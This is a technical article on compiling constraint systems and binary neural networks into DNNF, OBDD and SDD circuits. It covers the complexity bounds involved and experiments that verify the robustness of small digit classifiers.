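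Search-based methods have the same difficulty with parity. Regular resolution is a proof system that captures how classical backtracking solvers reason about clauses. De Colnet and Mengel studied regular resolution proofs that a parity system on a connected graph has no solution. They showed how to convert any such proof into a DNNF for a solvable system on the same graph, with only a polynomial increase in size. Since the DNNF must be large, the proof must be long. Gaussian elimination avoids this difficulty because it adds whole equations instead of working with clauses.

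A constraint language can allow counting in polynomial time without being guaranteed to compile into a small circuit. Berkholz and colleagues build on a theorem by Dyer and Richerby, which shows that counting takes polynomial time if the language is strongly balanced and is #P-complete otherwise. This condition also uses selection matrices, but it replaces each entry with the number of solutions in it. The matrix must again be a proper block matrix, and within each block the rows must be multiples of one another. In the parity matrix above, every entry contains one solution, so all the rows are equal and the condition holds. Compiling has a stricter condition, because the solutions themselves must split into independent parts. Every strongly blockwise decomposable language is strongly balanced, but parity is strongly balanced without being strongly blockwise decomposable.

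| Constraints allowed | Satisfiability | Counting | Small circuit guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| equalities, disequalities, fixed values | polynomial | polynomial | yes |
| parity constraints | polynomial | polynomial | no |
| clauses x ∨ y | always satisfiable | #P-complete | no |
| all clauses with three literals | NP-complete | #P-complete | no |

A proof that a model's constraints have no small circuit would therefore rule out only one method of checking the model. Another method that exploits the structure of the constraints could still be fast.

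### Testing a given language

The criterion refers to all relations that one can define from a language, and there are infinitely many of them. The 2024 conference version of the work left open whether an algorithm can decide if a language meets it. The extended version gives an algorithm for each of the two criteria. For blockwise decomposability, it has three steps:

1. Find all relations on one or two variables that are definable from the language.
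2. Check whether these small relations suffice to define every relation in the language. If they do not, the language fails.
3. Find all relations on up to three variables that are definable from the small relations, and check whether each of them is blockwise decomposable. The language passes exactly if all of them are.

Parity fails in step 2. The two-variable relations definable from parity constraints cause no problem themselves, since they amount to equalities, disequalities and fixed values, but no combination of them can express that three variables have an odd sum. The two-bit language from earlier fails in step 3, where the combined constraint on x, y and z comes up.

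The algorithm is practical only for very small sets of values. There are 2^(d³) relations on three variables with d values, which is 256 for two values, about 134 million for three and 2⁶⁴ for four. Berkholz and colleagues also prove that step 3 can be replaced by an equivalent condition that involves only relations on two variables. Each of these relations must have a proper block matrix, and no two may divide the values of a shared variable in conflicting ways. Two relations conflict if two blocks of one both overlap the same two blocks of the other in the shared variable. The two-bit language has a conflict because the blocks for "first bit 0" and "first bit 1" both overlap the blocks for "second bit 0" and "second bit 1". In the four-value language, one definable relation groups the values as {a}, {b}, {c, d} and another as {a, b}, {c}, {d}. No two groups from the first both overlap the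 same two groups from the second. The remaining definable relations do not conflict either, so the language passes.

Berkholz and colleagues ask whether a simpler test exists and exactly how hard the decision problem is. They would also like an algebraic description of the languages that pass, using operations that combine several solutions into a new one. Such operations are central to the theory of which constraint languages are easy to decide.

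They call the results "largely negative" for practice, because most constraints that people want to compile will fall outside the languages with the guarantee. This is hard to dispute for Boolean variables, where a language that includes "if x then y" already lacks it. But the guarantee covers every arrangement of the constraints, so losing it means only that some arrangements need large circuits. The arrangements used in the proofs are expanders, which are about as far from trees as sparse graphs can be. A particular system of clauses may be much closer to a tree and compile into a small circuit.

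## Do the constraints that describe a neural network meet that guarantee?

A binary neural network becomes a constraint system with one variable for each input and one for each neuron. Each neuron contributes a constraint that relates its variable to the variables for its inputs. For example, the three-input neuron that fires when A + B − C − 1 ≥ 0 gets a variable z and a constraint on A, B, C and z. The constraint has eight solutions, one for each setting of A, B and C, because these three values determine z.

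The inputs of a network determine its first layer, the first layer determines the second, and so on. The constraints for a network with n inputs therefore have exactly 2ⁿ solutions, no matter how many neurons the network has. Each solution is a run of the network, listing the input and the value of every neuron. If we fix the output variable to 1, the remaining solutions are the runs in which the network accepts its input, so counting them gives the number of accepted inputs.

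### A two-input gate fails the test

The simplest neuron that combines two inputs is the and-gate z = x ∧ y, which fires if x + y − 2 ≥ 0. Its constraint has the solutions 000, 010, 100 and 111, with the variables in the order x, y, z. The selection matrix for x and z contains these values of y:

| | z = 0 | z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0, 1 | empty |
| x = 1 | 0 | 1 |

Exactly one entry is empty, because the and-gate cannot output 1 when x is 0. A proper block matrix cannot have this pattern, so the guarantee does not cover the and-gate. It does not cover the or-gate either, because that gate's matrix also has exactly one empty entry, at x = 1 and z = 0.

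Almost every other neuron fails too. For two-valued variables, the criterion allows only conjunctions of equalities, disequalities and fixed values. A neuron's inputs can take any combination of values, so such a conjunction cannot fix an input or require two inputs to be equal or different. It can only fix the output z or require z to equal or differ from one input. Only neurons that output a constant, copy one input or negate one input therefore pass, and a network made of such neurons is limited to the same functions.

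The theorem of Berkholz and colleagues implies that some systems built only from and-gates have only exponentially large DNNFs. But in these systems, several gates may output the same variable, or the gates may form a cycle, and neither happens in a feed-forward network. The theorem also concerns the worst arrangement of the constraints, which training may never produce.

The theorem also requires a fixed finite language, but neurons tend to have more inputs in larger networks, so no finite set of relations covers them all. This mismatch is harmless because adding relations to a language only adds systems. If and-gates alone already allow a system without a small circuit, a language that also includes larger neurons still allows it.

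### Hiding the inner neurons

A circuit for the full system records the value of every inner neuron, but most safety questions involve only the inputs and outputs. Hiding the inner variables never enlarges a DNNF and sometimes shrinks it a lot. For example, a network may have a complicated hidden layer but an output neuron that gives every hidden neuron weight 0 and always fires. The full system may need a very large circuit to represent the hidden layer, even though the input-output function is the constant true.

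Hiding variables usually makes counting harder, because two inputs of an or-gate that differed only in a hidden variable now overlap. De Colnet and colleagues explain that hiding many variables is intractable for structured d-DNNFs in general, but easy if the remaining variables determine the hidden ones. Networks meet this condition. For circuits built from gates, replacing each literal of a hidden gate variable with the constant true takes linear time and leaves the circuit deterministic. The count also stays the same, because each input of the network belongs to exactly one run.

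A small input-output circuit could therefore exist even where the full system has none, but one family of networks shows that this does not always happen. Each network in the family is built from a graph. It has an input x_v for each vertex v and, for each edge between u and v, a hidden neuron that fires if x_u + x_v ≥ 1. The output neuron fires if all hidden neurons do, that is, if their sum is at least the number of edges. The network computes the conjunction of the clauses x_u ∨ x_v over all edges. It accepts an input if the vertices set to 1 form a vertex cover of the graph, meaning that they include at least one end of every edge.

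For a cycle of four vertices, the network has four inputs, four hidden neurons and one output neuron. It accepts 7 of the 16 inputs:

- 1111
- 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110
- 1010 and 0101

It rejects 1100, for example, because both ends of the edge between the third and fourth vertices are 0. This function has a small DNNF, (x₁ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₄), because a vertex cover of the 4-cycle must contain one of the two pairs of opposite vertices. Four inputs satisfy each part, but 1111 satisfies both, so adding the two counts would include it twice. To make the circuit deterministic, we add the condition ¬x₁ ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₃) to the second part, which leaves it with three inputs and gives the correct total of 4 + 3 = 7.

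Large expanders do not allow such shortcuts. In *On Compiling Structured CNFs to OBDDs*, Bova and Slivovsky (2014) first proved that the clauses of certain expanders need OBDDs of exponential size, even if each variable occurs in at most three clauses. Bova and colleagues then extended the bound to DNNFs. Both papers are about formulas, but the bound also applies to the network above because it computes such a formula. With n inputs, the network has at most 1.5n hidden neurons and one output neuron, and every DNNF of its input-output function has size 2^Ω(n).

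The output neuron has up to 1.5n inputs. Replacing it with a tree of two-input and-gates leaves the function unchanged, so the bound also holds for networks in which no neuron has more than two inputs. These networks use only two relations, "and" and "or". Neither a growing number of inputs per neuron nor the presence of inner variables explains the circuit's size.

The example is limited because its hidden neurons use very few of the inputs, whereas every neuron in a fully connected network with weights of +1 and −1 uses all its inputs. There is also no reason to expect training to produce an expander.

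Satisfiability is trivial for this network and counting is #P-complete, just as for the clauses themselves. Robustness can be hard too. The network rejects the all-zero input, and the minimum number of bits that must be flipped to make it accept is the size of the graph's smallest vertex cover, which is 2 for the 4-cycle but NP-hard to find for graphs in general.

The DNNF bound applies only to the accepted inputs. The network rejects an input if some edge has both ends at 0, so the "or" of the terms ¬x_u ∧ ¬x_v is a DNNF for the rejected inputs, with only one small term per edge. If rejection is the forbidden output, this circuit makes it easy to check whether a rejection is still possible after some inputs have been fixed. It does not give the number of rejections, because one input can satisfy several terms. For the 4-cycle, each of the four terms is true for four inputs, which adds up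 to 16, but only 9 inputs are rejected. OBDDs and SDDs can be negated quickly, so they are exponentially large for both the accepted and the rejected inputs.

### Circuits that can subtract

Gaussian elimination quickly counts the solutions of a system of parity constraints, even though the smallest DNNF for such a system can be exponentially large. Some other kind of circuit might also allow quick counting of the inputs that any small network accepts. Arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply variables and constants, are an obvious candidate. Their constants may be negative, so terms can cancel. Weighted counting on a smooth d-DNNF already uses addition and multiplication, but a general arithmetic circuit does not have to be decomposable or deterministic.

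Cancellation can make a large difference. The determinant of an n × n matrix A is a sum of n! products, one for each permutation σ of the numbers from 1 to n, and half of the products (for n ≥ 2) have a minus sign. The permanent is the same sum without the minus signs:

PERM(A) = Σ_σ a₁,σ(1) · a₂,σ(2) · … · aₙ,σ(n)

In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reviews what is known about the determinant and the permanent. The determinant has polynomial-size arithmetic circuits, while computing the permanent is #P-complete even if every matrix entry is 0 or 1.

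A small network can have the permanent as its weighted count. Let its inputs be the n² bits x_ij of a black-and-white image with n rows and n columns, and let it accept exactly the permutation matrices, in which every row and every column contains a single 1. The hidden layer needs 2n + 1 neurons:

- one neuron for each row, which fires if the row contains at least one 1
- one neuron for each column, which fires if the column contains at least one 1
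- one neuron that fires if the whole image contains at most n ones

The output neuron fires if all the other neurons do. If each of the n rows has at least one 1 and there are at most n 1s in total, then each row has exactly one, and the same is true of the columns. For 28 × 28 pixel images, a common size for handwritten digits, the network has 784 inputs and only 58 neurons.

Suppose a 1 at position (i, j) has weight a_ij and every 0 has weight 1. The weight of a permutation matrix is then the product of the a_ij at its ones, so the total weight of the accepted inputs is the permanent of A. For n = 2, the network accepts two images, with weights a₁₁a₂₂ and a₁₂a₂₁, and their sum is the permanent. If the weights are instead probabilities, with each x_ij independently equal to 1 with probability p_ij < 1, the probability of acceptance is the product of all the 1 − p_ij times the permanent of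 the matrix with entries p_ij / (1 − p_ij).

A polynomial-size arithmetic circuit for this network's weighted count would therefore compute the permanent. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that no such circuit exists. The conjecture is called VP ≠ VNP, where VP is the class of polynomials (of polynomial degree) with polynomial-size arithmetic circuits, and VNP contains the sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. On 23 November 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the conjecture. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's proof gives the larger bound, 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), and OpenAI's has exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds hold for ordinary numbers.

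The conjecture is equivalent to the statement that some family of polynomial-size networks has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits for its weighted count. The permutation network gives one direction. For the other, one can write each gate's constraint as a small polynomial that is 1 if the constraint holds and 0 otherwise. The weighted count is then a sum, over all settings of the inputs and neurons, of the product of these polynomials and the weights, which puts it in VNP. If VP and VNP were equal, every family of polynomial-size networks would therefore have polynomial-size circuits for its weighted count.

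The bound means little for networks of realistic size because it grows slowly, though faster than any polynomial. If the constant hidden in the Ω were 1, the bound for n = 256 would be 2¹⁶ = 65,536 gates, the same as the number of entries in the matrix. Aaronson notes that the best known circuits have about 2ⁿ gates. For n = 28 that is around 270 million, which is large but feasible.

The result also leaves open how hard it is to compute the count for particular weights, because an algorithm can work with the digits of the numbers as well as add and multiply them. Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean circuits, so VP ≠ VNP does not imply the corresponding separation for Boolean circuits. The belief that no fast algorithm exists still rests on the permanent being #P-complete.

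The permutation network shows how much harder counting can be than checking satisfiability. With equal weights, the network accepts n! inputs. But with some inputs fixed to 0, counting the accepted inputs that remain means computing the permanent of a 0-1 matrix, which is #P-complete. Checking whether any remain means checking whether each row can be matched to a different column, which standard algorithms do in polynomial time. Fixing inputs takes little computation on a compiled circuit, so a small d-DNNF for this network would make all of these counts easy to compute.

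### Wiring that is close to a tree

The results so far place no restriction on the wiring. Many of the difficulties disappear if the wiring is close to a tree, and treewidth measures how close it is. A tree decomposition of a graph arranges sets of vertices, called bags, in a tree. Both ends of every edge must appear together in some bag, and the bags containing a given vertex must form a connected part of the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. A tree has treewidth 1, a cycle has 2, a k × k grid has k, and a graph whose k vertices are all joined to one another has k − 1.

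*A dichotomy for succinct representations of homomorphisms* (Berkholz and Vinall-Smeeth, 2022) determines which wirings guarantee small circuits when the constraints may use any relations. The result assumes a fixed limit on the number of variables in a constraint, and it depends on the treewidth of the graph that joins two variables if they occur in the same constraint. If the treewidth of these graphs stays below a constant, a polynomial-time algorithm compiles every system with such a wiring into a deterministic circuit on which counting is fast. If the treewidth is unbounded, some systems with these wirings require circuits larger than any fixed polynomial, even when the circuits may be non-deterministic. This lower bound does not depend on any complexity assumption.

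For binary networks, the positive half of this theorem is more useful than the negative half. The hard systems in the proof have variables with many values. In the basic case, each of k variables ranges over the vertices of a large graph, and the solutions are the sets of k vertices all joined to one another. A neuron's variable has only two values, and if the number of inputs per neuron is also limited, compilation takes time exponential in the treewidth but polynomial in everything else. A treewidth that grows like log n therefore still gives a polynomial-size circuit.

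A neuron with n inputs gives this graph a treewidth of at least n, because the graph joins all of the neuron's variables to one another. The incidence graph avoids this. It has a vertex for each variable and each constraint, and it joins each constraint to the variables that occur in it. The incidence graph of a single neuron is therefore a star, which has treewidth 1 regardless of the number of inputs.

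Small incidence treewidth is not enough if the constraints are arbitrary. A single constraint's incidence graph is a star, which has treewidth 1, even if that constraint encodes the whole expander formula. De Colnet and colleagues therefore also limit the number of states of a constraint. When a given subset of its variables is assigned values, the number of states is the number of different requirements that can remain on the other variables, depending on those values. A clause has at most two states, since either it is already satisfied or at least one of its remaining literals must be true.

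The compilation method first builds a small circuit for each constraint, arranged to fit the tree decomposition of the whole system. It then describes the gates of these circuits by clauses with extra variables, compiles the clauses, and hides the extra variables. This takes time 2^O(wk) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the system, where w bounds the width of the constraints' circuits and k is the incidence treewidth. Because wk is in the exponent, the method is efficient only for constraints with few states.

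For a neuron, the states correspond to the partial sums that can still affect the outcome. The output variable at most doubles their number.

| The neuron fires if | Number of states of the condition | Small circuit at constant treewidth |
|---|---|---|
| all inputs are 1, or at least one is | 2 | guaranteed |
| at least c of n inputs are 1, with c constant | at most proportional to c | guaranteed |
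| at least half of n inputs are 1 | up to about n/2 | not covered |
| an integer-weighted sum reaches a threshold, with absolute weights adding up to W | at most 2W + 1 | guaranteed if W is constant |

Neurons in trained binary networks usually resemble the third row, because they have many inputs and fire when the inputs in favor outweigh those against. For such a neuron with n inputs, the exponent is at least of order n, so the bound is no better than checking all 2ⁿ input combinations.

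Direct counting tolerates more states. de Colnet and colleagues give an algorithm that counts solutions without compiling, in time proportional to w^(2k) times the size of the system, where w now counts states. Since w is the base and not part of the exponent, the time is polynomial for majority-like constraints if k is constant. The algorithm covers conditions such as "at least c of these literals are true". A neuron that fires if at least c of its n inputs are 1 can be rewritten as two of them:

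- At least c of the inputs and c copies of ¬z are true.
- At least n − c + 1 of the negated inputs and n − c + 1 copies of z are true.

If z is 1, the first condition requires at least c active inputs and the second holds automatically. If z is 0, the first holds automatically and the second requires fewer than c active inputs. The rewriting at most roughly doubles the treewidth, so counting takes polynomial time for networks of majority neurons with tree-like wiring.

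Fully connected layers are far from tree-like. The incidence graph of a layer with n inputs and m neurons connects every input to every neuron's constraint, so its treewidth is min(n, m). When m ≤ n, a tree decomposition of width m has bags that each contain all m constraints and one input. A layer with 784 inputs and 30 neurons therefore has treewidth 30. With about 393 states per neuron, w^(2k) is 393⁶⁰, or more than 10¹⁵⁵.

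Sparse wiring on an image is less extreme but still grid-like. Calí and Razgon (2025), in *On complexity of restricted fragments of Decision DNNF*, consider a square grid of variables with constraints between neighbours. If decision diagrams may also split into independent parts, the row constraints have a diagram of linear size, and so do the column constraints, even with the same variable order. The full grid combines both sets of constraints and needs an exponentially large DNNF. A network with one group of neurons for horizontal neighbours and another for vertical neighbours can therefore be hard to compile, even though each group alone is easy.

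The guarantee by de Colnet and colleagues for d-DNNFs may not hold for current compilers, which mostly produce decision DNNFs, whose or-gates each branch on one variable. Calí and Razgon point out that no one knows whether CNF formulas with small incidence treewidth k always have decision DNNFs of size f(k) · n^a, with an exponent a that does not depend on k. They recall that the answer is no for structured decision DNNFs, because adding a single clause over all variables to a simple formula can force the exponent of n to grow with k. In a network, a neuron that reads every input can have the same effect.

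A CNF formula can have a small circuit even if its treewidth is large. Bova and Slivovsky proved that a formula has a polynomial-size OBDD if its variables can be ordered so that those in each clause are consecutive. Such clauses can be long and overlap heavily, which makes the treewidth large.

In a simple example, each hidden neuron fires if some input in its window is 1, and the output neuron fires only if all the hidden neurons do. The diagram reads the inputs from left to right and needs to store only the position of the most recent 1. A window that is still open already contains a 1 if it began at or before that position. If a window closes without a 1, the diagram rejects immediately. This leaves at most i + 1 possibilities after i inputs, so the diagram has about n²/2 nodes in total.

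### Networks with a narrow first layer

A similar argument gives a guarantee for fully connected networks with few neurons in the first layer. Suppose there are m of them and all weights from the n inputs are +1, −1 or 0. An OBDD can read the inputs one by one and keep track of m partial sums, one for each neuron. After i inputs, each partial sum has at most i + 1 possible values, because every input changes it by at most one step in a fixed direction. The diagram therefore needs at most (i + 1)^m nodes for the next input, and the total over all n inputs is at most

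1^m + 2^m + … + n^m ≤ n(n + 1)^m.

Once the diagram has read all inputs, the m sums determine the first layer, and the first layer determines all later layers, so the bound does not depend on the number, width or weights of those later layers. Bova and Slivovsky use the same principle for clauses, where the number of different formulas that can remain after the first i variables are assigned limits the size of the OBDD.

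The three-input neuron has m = 1 and n = 3, so the sum gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 nodes. Its actual diagram, which tests the inputs in the order C, A, B, has only four. After C and A, the partial sum is −1, 0 or 1. At −1 the neuron cannot reach the threshold of 1, and at 1 it has already reached it, so B needs to be tested only when the partial sum is 0.

For a fixed m, the bound is polynomial in n, but m is in the exponent. For 784 inputs it has these values:

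| Neurons in the first layer | n(n + 1)^m for n = 784 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 615,440 |
| 2 | about 480 million |
| 3 | about 3.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 30 | about 5 × 10⁸⁹ |

The number for 30 neurons is far below the 2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10²³⁶ possible inputs, but no computer could store such a diagram.

Larger integer weights raise the bound. If the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most W, its partial sum takes at most W + 1 values and the bound becomes n(W + 1)^m. With arbitrary real weights, every setting of the first i inputs may give a different sum, so the argument only limits the number of nodes for the next input to 2ⁱ.

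No compiler can avoid exponential growth in m for all networks. An expander network with m hidden neurons needs about 2m/3 inputs, and any further inputs can have weight 0. Every DNNF of such a network has size at least 2^Ω(m), even though the partial-sum bound applies to it. For weights of +1, −1 and 0, the worst case therefore lies between 2^Ω(m) and n(n + 1)^m. The diagram of a particular network may be much smaller than the upper bound, because an OBDD merges combinations of partial sums that lead to the same decision for every setting of the remaining inputs. The number of combinations that merge depends on the weights, including those of later layers.

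## How is a binary neural network compiled, and how large a network has been done?

To compile a binary neural network, the compiler first turns each neuron into a decision diagram, then combines these diagrams into a single circuit for the network. The first stage is fast if the neurons have few inputs or simple weights. The second stage usually takes most of the computation.

### One neuron

As in the partial-sum argument, a neuron's diagram tests the inputs one by one. After the first i of the n inputs are set, the remaining inputs keep their weights and form a smaller neuron with a new threshold. Settings of the first i inputs that leave the same function share a node.

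For arbitrary real weights, that argument only limits the number of nodes for the next input to 2ⁱ. The untested inputs give a second limit. If we sort their 2^(n−i) settings by weighted sum, the smaller neuron accepts every setting from some point in the list upwards, so at most 2^(n−i) + 1 functions are possible, two of which are constant. The first limit grows with i while the second shrinks, and they cross at about i = n/2, so the diagram has O(2^(n/2)) nodes. Shi and colleagues take this bound from Chan and Darwiche (2003), whose algorithm builds the diagram in O(n · 2^(n/2)) time.

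Adding up the smaller of the two limits at each level gives at most 57 test nodes for a neuron with nine inputs. For 256 inputs, the middle level alone could have about 3 × 10³⁸ nodes. Compiling a single neuron is NP-hard, so a much better bound for arbitrary weights is unlikely.

Small integer weights give small diagrams, as the partial-sum bound implies. If W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold, Shi and colleagues build a diagram with O(nW) nodes in O(nW) time. They fill in a table with one row for each input and one column for each possible remaining threshold. From the cell for input i and threshold j, a 0 leads to the next row in the same column and a 1 leads to the next row in column j − wᵢ. After the last input, the diagram accepts if the remaining threshold is 0 or less.

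We can turn real weights into integers by scaling them up and cutting them off after a fixed number of digits. The neuron that fires when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52 becomes 11A + 9B − 10C ≥ 5 if we multiply by 10 and drop the decimals. It accepts the same four inputs, and W is 35. Dropping the decimals without multiplying first gives A − C ≥ 0, which also accepts the all-zero input, so a neuron compiled with too few digits may differ from the original.

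The simplest case is a neuron that fires if at least k of its n inputs are 1. Its diagram is a grid in which a 1 moves down a row and a 0 moves right by a column. After k ones it accepts, and after n − k + 1 zeros it rejects, because too few inputs are left to reach k. The grid therefore has k(n − k + 1) test nodes. For "at least 3 of 5" it has 3 × 3 = 9. The table shows which input each node tests and, in brackets, how many settings of the untested inputs lead to acceptance:

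| | no 0 so far | one 0 | two 0s |
|---|---|---|---|
| no 1 so far | x₁ (16) | x₂ (5) | x₃ (1) |
| one 1 | x₂ (11) | x₃ (4) | x₄ (1) |
| two 1s | x₃ (7) | x₄ (3) | x₅ (1) |

The input 10110 follows the path x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ and reaches its third 1 at x₄, so the diagram accepts it without testing x₅. Each count in the first two rows is the sum of the count below it and the count to its right (0 if there is no node to the right). The count at the top left node is the total number of accepted inputs, 16 of 32. A neuron that fires if at least 392 of 784 inputs are 1 needs 392 × 393 = 154,056 nodes, which a computer can build in a fraction of a second.

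Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, use these grids for networks in which all weights and neuron outputs are +1 or −1. Each neuron also has several real-valued parameters. It multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the products and a bias b, rescales the result with constants from training (a step called batch normalization), and outputs the sign. None of the real numbers make the diagram larger. An input times its weight is +1 if the two have the same sign and −1 if they do not. If a of the n inputs agree with their weights, the products add up to a − (n − a) = 2a − n. With mean μ, standard deviation σ, scale α > 0 and shift γ, the neuron outputs +1 if α(2a − n + b − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0, or equivalently if

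a ≥ ½(n + μ − b − γσ/α).

Since a is a whole number, the right-hand side can be rounded up to an integer k. The neuron then fires if at least k of its n inputs agree with their weights. This condition gives the same grid as before, but with the two exits swapped at inputs of weight −1. If α is negative, one counts disagreements instead.

*Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a longer journal version of this work, gives the example of a neuron that outputs +1 if −x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2.7 ≥ 0. This holds when the number of true conditions among x₁ = −1, x₂ = +1 and x₃ = +1 is at least (3 − 2.7)/2 = 0.15. The threshold rounds up to k = 1, so the neuron fires if any one of the three is true.

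The final layer has one score for each class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score. Comparing two classes gives another "at least k" constraint on the hidden neurons whose weights for the two classes differ. With ten classes, each must score higher than nine others to be the output, which makes 90 constraints.

### Joining the neurons

Each neuron's diagram is easy to query by itself. Connecting the diagrams as the neurons are connected gives a circuit for the whole network, but that circuit is generally not decomposable because neurons in the same layer share inputs. Shi and colleagues therefore compile the circuit again, into an SDD. They start with a small SDD for each network input and work up through the circuit, conjoining, disjoining or negating the SDDs of each gate's inputs.

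Each join takes polynomial time but, as with a series of properties, can multiply the size. Three diagrams of 1,000 nodes could grow to a million nodes after one join and a billion after two. For m diagrams of s nodes each, the limit is sᵐ, so it grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For example, a majority neuron with 36 inputs has a grid of 18 × 19 = 342 nodes. For 15 such neurons the limit is 342¹⁵, or about 10³⁸, although there are only 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) possible inputs. The actual diagram is smaller, but in practice one has to run the compiler to find out by how much.

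BDD4BNN compiles one layer at a time. It gives each neuron in the layer a new variable and builds a diagram requiring that variable to equal 1 exactly when the neuron fires. It then conjoins these diagrams into one that describes which outputs of the layer go with which inputs. Finally, it conjoins the layer's diagram with the one for the earlier layers and hides the variables between them. According to the 2023 article, hiding variables takes exponential time in the worst case but worked well in the experiments.

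A network with two hidden neurons shows the procedure. Let y₁ be the neuron from the example above, with −1 written as 0, so that it fires on every input except x₁x₂x₃ = 100. Let y₂ fire if at least two of the three inputs are 1, and let the output neuron fire if y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0. The first layer's diagram has eight solutions, one for each input:

| Inputs x₁x₂x₃ | y₁y₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 000, 001, 010 | 10 | 1 |
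| 100 | 00 | 0 |
| 011, 101, 110, 111 | 11 | 0 |

Hiding y₁ and y₂ leaves a diagram that accepts 000, 001 and 010. The pattern y₁y₂ = 01 never occurs, so the compiler can ignore it when it builds the second layer. If only inputs that differ from 000 in at most one bit matter, the pattern 11 does not occur either.

Zhang and colleagues call this shortcut input propagation, and compiling large networks depends on it. The 2023 article tests it on a network with 100 inputs, hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons, and ten classes (written 100:50:20:10), for all images within two flips of a given one. Compilation took 0.42 seconds with the shortcut and did not finish in eight hours without it. Only 5,051 images are within two flips, including the given one, so at most 5,051 of the 2⁵⁰ patterns in the first hidden layer can occur.

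Conjoining the neurons of a layer one after another produces large intermediate diagrams, so BDD4BNN splits the layer in half, compiles each half recursively and joins the two results. For a 100:100:50:10 network and up to four flips, this reduced the time from 6,319 to 1,599 seconds.

In the 2023 article, Zhang and colleagues also tried writing the network as clauses and giving them to a general compiler. The existing encoding they used describes the 100:100:50:10 network and its neighbourhood with about 908,000 variables and 1.6 million clauses. Conjoining the clauses' diagrams did not finish within eight hours for any of the four networks tested, even for two flips. Working directly from the neurons took at most 1,773 seconds for the same tasks. A grid represents a neuron's whole count at once, whereas the clauses spread the count over many auxiliary variables and the compiler has to reassemble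 it.

### Digit classifiers compiled over all images

Each of Shi and colleagues' digit networks tells two digits apart in images of 16 × 16 black-or-white pixels, so there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible inputs. The networks are convolutional, meaning each layer applies a small filter at regularly spaced positions. A 3 × 3 filter moves over the image two pixels at a time and produces a 7 × 7 grid of outputs. A 2 × 2 filter reduces this to a 3 × 3 grid, and a single output neuron takes those nine values as input. Shi and colleagues trained the networks with smooth activations, then replaced these with step functions.

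The network that tells 0 from 1 correctly classified 98.74% of test images. Its exact SDD, which covers every possible image, has 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges.

The network's wiring probably explains much of this small size. If each layer has one filter, as the description suggests, the network has 59 neurons with at most nine inputs each, and only 22 different weights apart from the biases. Each neuron in the second layer depends on a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, and adjacent patches share just one row or column. The filters never reach the last three rows and columns, so at most 169 of the 256 pixels can affect the decision. A fully connected layer, where every neuron takes every pixel as input, has none of these advantages.

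The SDD allowed analyses that would be infeasible by running the network on each image. For one image of a 0, Shi and colleagues found three white pixels that, as long as they stay white, guarantee the network classifies the image as a 0 whatever the other 253 pixels are. They then filled in the rest to look like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. They also used the SDD to find that one neuron in the second layer had no effect on the output. Checking whether a neuron's output is unaffected by one of its inputs is NP-hard in general but takes linear time on an SDD.

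The most informative comparison is between two networks for telling 1 from 2. They have the same architecture and training data and differ only in the random seed:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| SDD nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness, all images | 11.77 flips | 3.62 flips |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 flips | 13 flips |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 flips | 2.61 flips |

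The accuracies differ by only 1.25 percentage points, but the first network is on average more than three times as robust as the second. However, that average is over all 2²⁵⁶ images, almost all of which look like random noise. On real digits, the first network is only about 1.7 times as robust. Flipping a single pixel also changed the second network's answer on some test images.

The SDD sizes differ by a factor of six, even more than the robustness does. The two networks have the same architecture, so the size of a compiled network depends heavily on the weights learned in training. Bounds based on the architecture alone can therefore be far from the actual size.

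### Smaller diagrams for single neurons

These digit networks were all compiled with Chan and Darwiche's algorithm, which needs a variable order for each neuron. A neuron with n inputs has n! possible orders, and the choice affects the size of its diagram. *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (Tang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2023) avoids choosing an order in advance by adapting boosting, a machine learning method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one.

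Their algorithm treats the neuron as a function to be learned from a complete list of its 2ⁿ inputs and outputs, and builds the diagram from the top down, one layer at a time:

1. Choose the input variable that best separates the accepted from the rejected inputs, giving more weight to nodes where the two are still mixed.
2. Split every node in the current layer on this variable.
3. Merge new nodes that have a similar share of accepted inputs.

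The algorithm stops when its measure of the remaining mixture falls below 1/2ⁿ. The diagram is then exact, because the error rate never exceeds this measure and a single wrong input would give an error rate of 1/2ⁿ.

All nodes in a layer test the same variable, but a later layer can test that variable again, so the result is not an OBDD. Some of its paths may require a variable to be both 0 and 1, so finding a path to acceptance does not prove that an accepted input exists. Tang and colleagues convert the diagrams into ordinary circuits and connect these into a circuit for the network, which can then be compiled into an SDD as before.

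The diagram has size O((n²/ρ⁴) ln(1/ρ)), where n is the number of inputs and ρ is the neuron's margin. The margin is the smallest distance between the weighted sum and the threshold over all possible inputs, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. If several sets of weights compute the same function, ρ is the largest value among them. A large margin guarantees a small diagram, but a neuron that uses many inputs cannot have a large margin. With inputs of +1 and −1, flipping input i changes the sum by 2|wᵢ|, so if the flip can change the decision, |wᵢ| must be at least ρ times the sum of the absolute weights. When this holds for all n inputs, ρ is at most 1/n and the bound is at least of order n⁶. For nine inputs, n⁶ is over 500,000, whereas an OBDD never needs more than 57 test nodes. For majority neurons, the grid is also far smaller than the bound.

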